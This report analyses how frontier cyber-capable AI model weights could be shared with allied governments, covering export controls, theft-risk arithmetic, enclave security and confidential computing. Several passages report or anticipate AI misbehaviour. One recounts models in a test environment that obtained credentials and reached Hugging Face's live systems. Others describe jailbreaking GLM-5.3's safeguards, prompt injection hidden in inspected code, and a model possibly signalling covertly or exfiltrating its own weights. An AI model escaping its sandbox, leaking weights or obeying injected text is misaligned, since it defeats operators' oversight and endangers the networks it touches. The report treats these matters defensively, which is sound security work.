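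Some evidence also suggests that the government had reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. This makes it harder to see the order as a neutral safety measure, although the government could still have been right about the risk even if its motives were mixed.

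The government lifted the controls in stages after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. It allowed a partial release of Mythos 5 to vetted American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic announced the return of both models on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court, while Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams had lost access, sued the government. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That is plausible advice for a developer, but an allied agency would not have been a party to Anthropic's negotiations, even if it was already using Mythos to check critical systems, as many allied governments were.

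### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of a control like this depends on whether it covers the model's weights, dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model.

The case for controlling weights is the strongest, since weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected customers using the hosted model in June, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

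Export controls apply less obviously to a model's outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. Working attack code is much more likely to be covered than a note identifying the faulty line in the agency's tax software. Sharing only outputs carries the least risk of theft, but the developer should still have someone check the reports before sending them, and should leave out working exploits that the agency doesn't need for repairs.

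A ban on all foreign use has the weakest legal basis, because it is unclear whether remote use is an export. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too poor to stop dangerous outputs from reaching foreigners, so only a complete ban would work. The two sides dispute the facts on which that argument depends.

This analysis works well for full transfer and for an ordinary hosted account. A sealed copy is harder to classify, because the ally has the file but can only use the model. BIS would probably treat it as an export of weights, since its 2025 rule focused on the physical location of weights and encryption does not change where the file is. Encryption might still make BIS more willing to grant a licence. Hosted fine-tuning is also hard to classify, because the customer changes the weights without ever receiving them. That looks more like access than export, and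 in 2025 BIS listed fine-tuning among the uses that a narrow interface could serve.

The June order, as Anthropic described it, covered all foreign access and so had the weakest legal footing of the three. It still took effect because the company complied within hours. Rozenshtein's distinction is therefore more useful for predicting what a court might eventually uphold than whether an ally's service will keep running in the short term.

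### The law since November 2026

The rule that repealed 4E091 also introduced new controls, but on computing power. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the same chips in third countries. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule and wrote its text.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The control also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. BIS attached the restriction to the shipment of the chips, so it did not have to declare remote use an export.

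This matters to the cyber agency only if it wants a copy of the model, since it would then need chips to run it. If it put them in a commercial data centre that also served Chinese companies, exporting the chips might require a licence. The agency could avoid that problem by keeping them in its own building and not letting anyone else use them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (a US treaty ally), unless the recipient is American-owned and qualifies for an exclusion.

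For the models themselves, Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule mentions no replacement for 4E091. The Remote Access Security Act would not replace it by itself, because the act covers remote access to technology that is already controlled. The executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their models before release, but expressly creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that developers can treat the invitation as truly voluntary, since Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and still received the June letter.

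Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this improvisation with a framework with proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar two days before the letter arrived, including mandatory outside testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Such a framework would also help allies, even if its standards were strict, because they could find out in advance what they had to do to qualify.

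Until then, the absence of an entry for weights should give the developer little reassurance. Before shipping a sealed copy, the developer can ask BIS for a formal classification and an advisory opinion, and apply for a licence if BIS wants one. The government could still change its position later, but written permission would make a sudden objection less likely. The developer could also build the site to the security requirements in the repealed rule, which no longer have legal force for weights but show in detail what BIS once considered adequate for a copy held abroad.

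The hosted account needs less paperwork and is easier to cut off. The agency should give the developer the analysts' names and nationalities from the start. Officials could then identify whom to exempt from another order covering every foreign national, though the list itself would not protect the analysts.

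## Estimating the risk of theft when more parties hold a copy

Even with a licence to ship the sealed copy for the defence ministry's network, the developer and the US government would have to judge how much more likely theft becomes once a second organisation holds the weights. Nobody has good statistics, partly because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. The developer and the government can still make a rough estimate from how likely each site is to have its copy stolen and how much the copy would be worth to the thief.

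### Attackers, routes and security levels

The fullest public account of how someone might steal weights comes from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level:

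| Level | Attackers the site can probably stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
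| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The leading states can each year run more than 100 operations of the kind SL4 security is meant to stop, but only a handful of the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop. A model that finds software flaws is an obvious target for the more common operations and might be important enough for a top-priority one. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that an internet-connected model could not yet be protected against top-priority state operations, and that the necessary measures would take perhaps five years to develop.

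"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve suppliers, physical entry or recruiting staff. Another is to target an additional, less secure copy of the data, which would include an ally's copy if its site were less secure than the developer's.

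For each route to stealing the weights, Nevo and colleagues scored each class of attacker's chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). They gave criminal groups and insiders a 3 for looking for a less secure copy, and both classes of state operation a 5. Criminals got a 4 for bribing or otherwise winning over an employee. Breaking into a network with no outside connection is much harder, and an ordinary state operation got a 2 for it and a top-priority one a 4.

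The scores are useful for comparing attack routes, but not as yearly probabilities of theft. They assume an average technology company with SL1 security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a site has an 80% chance of losing its weights. The experts also disagreed much more about states, the attackers most likely to want the agency's copy, than about amateurs and criminals, so the scores for states are the least certain.

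### What has emerged about developers since 2024

The developer's own security matters too, because sharing adds to the existing risk of theft from the developer. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues found that frontier companies had not fully adopted several basic measures, such as keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

A year later, another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), still described the companies' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks, so they are weak evidence of how well its defences would hold.

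In July 2026, OpenAI was running several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in a test environment it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fended off the attack, though The Decoder reports that this took real effort. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor isolation rather than any intent by the models.

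No weights were stolen in this incident, but it involved a way out that the operators didn't know about, which is what a thief needs. None of this evidence shows a particular developer's security level. If the developer insists that the ally reach SL4, the ally can reasonably ask what level the developer has reached.

### Combining the risks

Let p₁ be the chance that the first custodian loses its copy in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The first keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p₁. If thefts at different sites are independent, the chance that every site keeps its copy is the product of these probabilities. The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

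P(at least one theft) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the custodians are multiplied together. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones:

| Custodians | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| The developer alone, at 5% | 5% |
| The developer and four others, all at 5% | About 23% |
| The developer at 5% and one ally at 20% | 24% |
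| The same pair, if the ally cuts its risk to 10% | 14.5% |
| The same pair, if the developer cuts its risk to 1% instead | About 21% |

One weak site adds slightly more risk of theft than four strong ones. Money for security is also best spent at the weak site, here the ally's, because halving its risk lowers the total far more than almost eliminating the developer's.

The extra risk from a new site is its own chance of theft multiplied by the chance that all the existing sites stay safe. If an ally has a 20% chance of theft, giving it a copy adds 19 percentage points to the total risk when the developer's own chance is 5%, but only 10 when the developer's chance is 50%. Sharing therefore adds less risk when the developer's security is poor, though that poor security is then the more urgent problem.

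A well-run copy at the defence ministry could be safer than the developer's original, because the ministry's network has no internet connection, while the developer has to serve customers online and give its researchers access to the model. The extra copy would still increase the total risk of theft, because no site has zero risk.

Custodians should count the sites that hold a copy rather than the governments. If the ministry keeps a backup in a second building or gives a copy to a contractor, the formula needs another term for each extra site.

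To estimate the risk at a real site, a developer could list the likely attackers, check which of the 38 routes the site leaves open, and hire a team to attempt a break-in. The estimate will be a range. For example, if the risk of theft is 5% from the developer and between 2% and 20% from the ally, the total risk is about 7% to 24%. If the developer would refuse to share the weights at one end of that range and agree at the other, it needs a better inspection before it decides.

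### When custodians share the same software

The risks of theft at different sites are probably not independent. Custodians of the same model are likely to run it with the same software on the same kind of chip, so one flaw could let an attacker into every site.

If each site's total risk stays the same, a flaw shared by all sites can make at least one theft less likely. Suppose five sites each have a 5% annual risk of theft, which includes a 2% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens all of them. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 16%, compared with about 23% if the risks were independent, because more of the thefts happen in the same year. If the sites could only be breached together, it would be 5%. Losing five copies at once is not five times as bad as losing one, because a thief needs only one copy.

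However, shared software may also raise the risk at each site. An attacker who wouldn't spend a million dollars to break into one ministry might do so if the same method worked on five. If the 2% chance of a common flaw comes on top of each site's existing 5%, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 24%. Shared software also weakens the evidence from a good record. If five sites all depended on nobody finding the same flaw, five years without a known theft does not amount to 25 separate tests.

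Finding and using such flaws has become cheap. Software makers often publish a repair in their source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, the entire budget of RAND's amateur class, so the 2024 scores for amateurs are probably too low now.

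Software makers disclosed so many critical flaws in October 2026 that the month became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one was in GitLab, a program many organisations use to store and manage their code. Such a flaw would be harder to exploit on the ministry's offline network, but it might go unpatched for longer because staff would have to bring in each patch by hand.

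### Leaks from allies and from the United States

A custodian's own staff may also steal the weights, and past spy cases offer some rough evidence about that risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team working on the American atomic bomb. The Americans relied on British vetting, and in 1945 Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and sold secrets for more than four years, including intelligence shared by Canada's Five Eyes partners. He copied files from a secure computer onto a floppy disk, then moved them to a memory stick.

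Leaks from the United States have exposed its allies' secrets as well as its own. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took a large archive of documents in 2013. The British government later told a court that the archive included about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. His superiors had already warned him about misusing classified information but had not cut off his access.

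Four famous cases are not enough to estimate a yearly rate of theft, because some spies have surely escaped detection and the estimate would also have to count the many people with similar access who never leaked anything. But the cases do show that an American site is not automatically safer than an allied one. Thefts can also stay hidden for years. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, so a custodian with no known thefts may already have had its copy stolen.

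Weights differ from intelligence reports in two ways that help the custodian. The first is size. Kimi K3 would fill more than a million floppy disks, at about 1.4 megabytes each, although a pocket-sized drive could hold the whole model. The second, more important difference is that analysts can use a model without opening the weights file, whereas an intelligence report is useless unless people read it. A site with a sealed copy could in principle let no single employee read the weights. The spy cases are therefore a better guide to the risk of full transfer than to the risk of sharing a sealed copy.

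Nevo and colleagues also cite two leaks of leading AI models, though they are less sure that one of them counts. One was LLaMA, which Meta had sent to approved researchers. The other was a model from Mistral, a French developer, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models seem to have leaked through a recipient rather than from the developer's own servers, and sharing weights with an ally carries the same risk.

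### What a thief gains, and for how long

Anyone can download an open model, so the value of stolen weights depends on how far they are ahead of the best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months early in the year.

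These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, but a thief would care more about its performance on unfamiliar problems.

For the cyber agency's model, the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models matters most. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months using Epoch AI's index. The two used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

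A joint British and American test in July compared Kimi K3, an open model, with the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best closed models often exploited a browser flaw to run code of their own choosing, but Kimi K3 never did. The test also measured how far Kimi K3 got. A model must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write the program's memory, before it can run its own code. Kimi K3 scored 32% on this test, ahead of the previous best open model at 24%. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

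Other open models have since overtaken Kimi K3. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at the time. So a thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had a model that could build complete attacks about five months before anyone could download a similar one.

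A copy loses much of its value to a thief as it ages. Suppose the ally's site has a 20% yearly risk of theft, spread evenly over the year, and the model would stay ahead of open ones for six months after its release. If the ally receives the model on release day, the chance that it is stolen while still ahead is about 11%. If the ally receives it three months later, the chance falls to about 5%. But the delay would leave the ally defending its networks with an older model.

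This benefit disappears if the developer replaces the copy with a new model every few months, because the site then always holds a model worth stealing. The benefit also depends on companies continuing to publish strong open models. A state whose own companies have private models better than the best open one would gain less from theft than these figures suggest.

An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a released one. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and his figures leave that time out. If a developer keeps a model private for four months and open models catch up six months after its release, a thief who takes it on the first day gets a ten-month lead. The thief also gets a model that isn't for sale, whereas criminals can often use a released model through a false or stolen account, although with safeguards in place. An ally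 that needs a model for daily work rather than early testing should usually wait for the released version.

Theft of a model leaves defenders less time to prepare. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with the best models can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A state that secretly steals a model shortens that period for its own targets, while a public leak like LLaMA's ends it for everyone.

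### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access adds no term to the formula, because the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. The main risk is that someone will use the account to copy the model's abilities.

One method is distillation, in which the copier collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. A more ambitious method, model extraction, uses the answers to work out the weights themselves. Nevo and colleagues score both lower than winning over an employee. Distillation gets 2 for criminals, 2 for ordinary state operations and 3 for top-priority state operations. For the same three groups, extraction gets 1, 2 and 3, and winning over an employee gets 4, 4 and 5. The experts agreed that the scores for attacks specific to AI were very uncertain, and Nevo and colleagues warn that the scores for distillation and extraction could change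 quickly.

Distillation also yields less than theft. The copier needs a base model and the chips to train it, and learns only from the answers it collects. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building attacks. The explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, because closed models refuse many such requests from the public, so a copier would collect few good examples.

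If it is right, the cyber agency's restricted account would be unusually valuable to someone trying to copy the model, because it has fewer safeguards and would produce answers that ordinary accounts don't. The developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much text can pass through each analyst's login, a measure that Nevo and colleagues include in SL3. The developer needn't see the agency's secrets to enforce this limit, because it can count the words that pass through an account without reading them. Someone copying the model would probably need far more words than an analyst checking tax software.

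The sealed copy has no outside check because it runs on a network with no connection to the developer. The ministry, or a spy inside it, could collect answers day and night without the developer knowing. The hardware that runs the model would have to enforce any limit on the number of answers.

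## Securing the site, staff and transport for an allied copy

Before the defence ministry can hold a sealed copy, it needs a secure building, a few trusted staff and a safe way to bring the weights in. The fullest public plan for such a site is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers. SL5 is the top level on RAND's security scale, meant to stop the most capable states. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

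Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The ministry would only run a finished model, so it can ignore the draft's sections on training and research. However, the draft offers little guidance on a site owned by another state.

### Inside the enclave

The weights sit in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that includes only the systems that need direct access to the weights. The enclave is part of a larger network with no outside connection, where the ministry's analysts would work. They would send code and questions to the enclave and receive answers.

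Only software that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. But a model that finds software flaws often needs to run a program to check whether a flaw is real. Thiergart and colleagues would run a model's experiments on confined machines outside the enclave, so the ministry would need a second set of computers.

The code under inspection is also a threat, because an attacker could hide text in it that hijacks the model reading it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area, scanning it automatically and having people review what the scan flags. They accept that existing detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker. Because the ministry's model would constantly read suspicious code, the ministry should expect some attacks to get through and restrict what the model can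 do on the network.

The building follows American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the enclave's racks need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might use such signals to communicate covertly.

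### What a cap on outbound data prevents

A hardware device at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave each second. It slows even an undetected theft, and it works the same way whether a spy, a hacker or the model itself is sending out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave the operator to set the limit, which should be based on the model's size and the likely attackers.

The time needed to send the weights out is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, is 22.4 trillion bits. Kimi K3's published file is smaller, at about 1.56 terabytes:

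| Outbound limit | 2.8 terabytes | 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 6 hours | About 3.5 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 259 days | About 144 days |
| 200 kilobits per second | About 3.5 years | About 2 years |

An operator should estimate how long a theft would take from the smallest version of the model that would be useful to a thief, even if the file on its own disks is larger. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy that version in under five months, perhaps before open models had caught up. At 200 kilobits per second, the copy would almost certainly be out of date by the time it was complete.

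The lower limit would still let the ministry work normally, because fifty busy analysts need only about 160 kilobits per second. To match the times in the table, a thief would have to fill the connection day and night, and the analysts would notice their answers slowing down.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the answers that need to leave the site. At the limit of 200 kilobits per second, a specialised 10-gigabyte model could be copied out in less than five days.

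Some valuable data is also small, such as an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long and would pass through in about a millisecond. A thief who already had the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen drive, could decrypt them with just the key.

The cap also does little to stop someone from copying a model through its answers. At four bytes per token, 200 kilobits per second allows about 540 million tokens a day, so the ministry would need a separate limit for each analyst as well. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. This would also give anyone copying the model less to learn from.

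The cap can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or plugging in a second cable, so it depends on the people who can enter the room.

### Carrying the weights to the ally

Thiergart and colleagues allow an organisation to have several enclaves but no direct network link between them. They require anything too large for the cap on outbound data to travel on encrypted physical media. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

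OpenAI has already delivered model weights by hand. In May 2025, a company representative with armed security carried locked metal briefcases into Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a model trained to reason through problems, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on a classified network, on its Venado supercomputer, for researchers from three nuclear laboratories.

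The laboratory's statement covers the installation but not the transport, and Vox doesn't mention encryption or keys. The delivery therefore shows that a developer will hand its weights to a government it trusts, but not how well the arrangements would have protected the weights from theft.

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the plan in January 2025 and reported o3 in classified use about seven months later, in August, even though it already had vetted staff and a supercomputer with 2,560 suitable chips. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the August announcement. A ministry that had to build its site first would wait longer and might receive a model even further behind the latest release.

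For a delivery to the ministry, the two sides could combine the draft's rules on encrypted media, two-person approval and divided keys:

1. Two of the developer's custodians encrypt the weights with a new key, add a digital signature and write the file to drives.
2. Couriers from both governments carry the drives in sealed cases, while the key stays with the developer.
3. Two custodians at the ministry check the seals and the signature, which would reveal any change to the file.
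4. The developer releases the key in parts, by separate routes, preferably straight into the hardware that will run the model.
5. Staff from both sides watch the destruction of the drives and sign a record of it.

If someone steals the encrypted drives in transit, the developer can destroy the key, so that nobody can open the stolen file, and start again with a new key. Escorts are still useful, mainly to prevent delays and tampering, but the handling of the key matters more. Couriers could also carry the drives in a diplomatic bag, which the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars customs officers from opening.

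Each new version of the model requires another delivery. Monthly updates would keep the ministry close to the frontier, but they would also give thieves twelve chances a year to steal the weights in transit.

### Who may enter, and how many

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels by how close they get to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Investigators also interview people at the top two levels and talk to their references. The operator rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months, with the top level screened most often. Only people at the top level may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present. Repair staff and suppliers need an escort throughout.

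The draft treats vetting by private companies as a weak point because they can't search all the records a government can. An allied ministry may therefore vet its staff better than the developer can. But the draft doesn't settle how to judge whether screening of foreign staff is equivalent. This matters to the United States, which relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. The United States could ask for the names of the ministry's custodians and the right to object to any of them.

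The number of custodians matters as well. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others:

| People with access | At least one willing thief | At least two willing thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 9.6% | About 0.4% |
| 50 | About 39% | About 9% |

If stealing the weights takes two people, the risk from a group of ten custodians is less than a twentieth of what it would be if one could act alone. The real benefit is probably smaller, since a foreign service that recruits one custodian may use that person to recruit or deceive another. The ministry can keep the group small because its analysts never need to enter the enclave, but if it wants two custodians on site at all hours, it will need about ten to cover shifts and holidays.

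Vetting also has to continue after someone is hired. Thiergart and colleagues propose linking monitoring to a process for suspending access, a step Jack Teixeira's superiors failed to take.

### Checking the machines and inspecting the site

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every other defence. Thiergart and colleagues propose testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that the chips hide their memory from the host computer and reject unsigned software. They also propose using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to look for tampering in critical hardware. Suppliers would have to impose the same security requirements on their subcontractors.

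If the developer supplies the machines for an allied copy, the ministry will worry about hidden ways into its classified network. If the ministry buys them, the developer will worry that someone has altered them to extract the weights. The two sides could buy more machines than they need and let each choose some at random to take apart and inspect.

Under the draft, the site's own security chief can certify that it meets the physical requirements. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives enough assurance, and a producing state would be unwise to accept it from an ally. Mitch and colleagues offer a stronger model, based on seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In their strictest proposal, the operator submits a security plan and then faces audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports and attempted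 break-ins by government testers. The operator must also report incidents, and the law protects staff who report problems.

Some of this would need to change for a foreign ministry. Mitch and colleagues rely on penalties and suspension. The US government can't fine another government, but it can withhold the next model or refuse to renew the lease on the current one. An employee who reported a problem directly to American officials might break the ally's secrecy laws, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on a lawful way to report problems.

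The ministry will also resist letting foreign inspectors near its secrets. It could put the enclave in a separate room with its own entrance and disconnect the analysts' network during visits. The inspectors could then trace every cable, test the outbound cap and compare the entry log with the list of custodians without seeing any queries. Short-notice visits would be more informative than scheduled ones because the ministry would have less time to hide a problem.

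### What an ally could manage today

| Requirement | Could a mid-sized ally meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Shielded, alarmed building | Probably, though an existing secure room may lack the power and cooling for accelerators |
| Vetted custodians working in pairs | Yes |
| Offline network with an outbound cap | Yes |
| Signed software only | Yes, if the developer supplies and maintains it |
| Reliable screening of hostile code | No, because nobody has a reliable method |
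| Accelerators that resist physical attack | No, because commercial chips have gaps |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to stop, and that better hardware takes years to develop. Developers need the same chips, so a producing state that insists on full SL5 protection would have to refuse every ally for now. It could instead require every security measure an ally can already carry out and share only released models, which are less valuable to a thief.

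The draft gives no costs. The closest guide is Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic infrastructure. The ministry would need dozens of accelerators rather than the thousands in Venado, but it would have to replace them regularly. Vox reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years.

Even the United States is short of suitable sites. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to congressional leaders in May that Los Alamos "remains the exception" and that the government had underinvested in similar capacity. OpenAI would benefit from that spending, but Lehane could also point to a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

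### One enclave or several

Isolation becomes more expensive with each country that receives a copy. Four allies would need four enclaves, four groups of custodians and four deliveries for every update. A hacker who got into one site couldn't reach the others over a network, but staff would have to carry every software fix to each site by hand. A backup in a second building would need the same protection as the original.

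Several allies could share one enclave instead. The draft allows the larger network around an enclave to include distant offices, connected by encrypted links, as long as each office meets the same security requirements. Analysts could then query a single copy, held in one of the countries, from a secure room in their own ministry. This would save money and leave fewer copies to steal.

But the queries would cross a border, and a cut cable would stop the service for everyone outside the host country. The defence ministry wants its own copy to avoid both problems. A shared enclave would be better suited to less sensitive work, such as checking the tax system's code, where the allies already accept some dependence on a hosted service.

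## Letting an ally run weights it cannot copy

The defence ministry wants to run the model on its own classified network, but the developer doesn't want the ministry to read the weights. A sealed copy is meant to satisfy both through confidential computing, a set of chip features that protect data while a computer is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the owner of an ordinary computer can then read them from its memory.

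Confidential computing moves the decryption into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the machine that the operating system and administrators can't look into. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. Here, the ministry would run the chip and the chipmaker would secure it. The developer would control the weights, and the ministry would control its own queries.

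### From encrypted file to running model

During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The sealed copy then works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The ministry can store it but can't open it.
2. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it is loading. Changing even one character of the software would change this fingerprint, known as the measurement.
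3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a random number that the key server has just supplied, and a new public key. The random number shows that the report is fresh. Only the protected memory holds the private key that matches the new public one. The accelerator, which will run the model, signs a report of its own.
4. The key server, run by the developer or someone it trusts, checks the signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
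5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key, locked so that only that protected memory can open it. The machine decrypts the weights there and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes much the same sequence, and NVIDIA has published a design for using attestation with closed models on customers' premises. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators also withhold their own session keys until the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

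The ministry's network has no outside connection, but its staff could carry the report to the developer and bring back the locked key. A thief who intercepted the key couldn't use it, because only the machine that made the report can open it. The protection slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from the encrypted link at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

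### Whom each step depends on

| Task | Who must be trusted | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | The maker certifies a fake chip or keeps a secret way into a real one |
| Writing the software | The developer and its suppliers | A flaw exposes the weights, or hidden code records the ministry's queries |
| Approving the software | Whoever keeps the list | The list includes a version that saves readable weights to disk |
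| Releasing the key | Whoever runs the key server | The server unlocks the wrong machine, or its operator refuses to unlock the right one |
| Housing the machine | The ministry | Someone opens the case and attacks the hardware |

The ally may find the chip makers the hardest to accept. All three are American, so the producing state might be able to compel their help, and the ally can't inspect how they handle their signing keys.

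The ally can check the software more easily. It could ask for the source code, build the program itself and confirm that the result has the same measurement as the version on its machine. NVIDIA's design also lets the customer decide what enters the model, where the answers go and what the system records.

Google tested this kind of mutual secrecy with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an evaluation organisation, in a pilot announced in August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The institute could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The machines were in Google's cloud, so Google had to trust the institute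 much less than a developer would have to trust the ministry.

### Splitting the key

Whoever runs the key server decides whether the model can start. The parties can divide that power by splitting the decryption key into n shares, so that any k shares can rebuild the key and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

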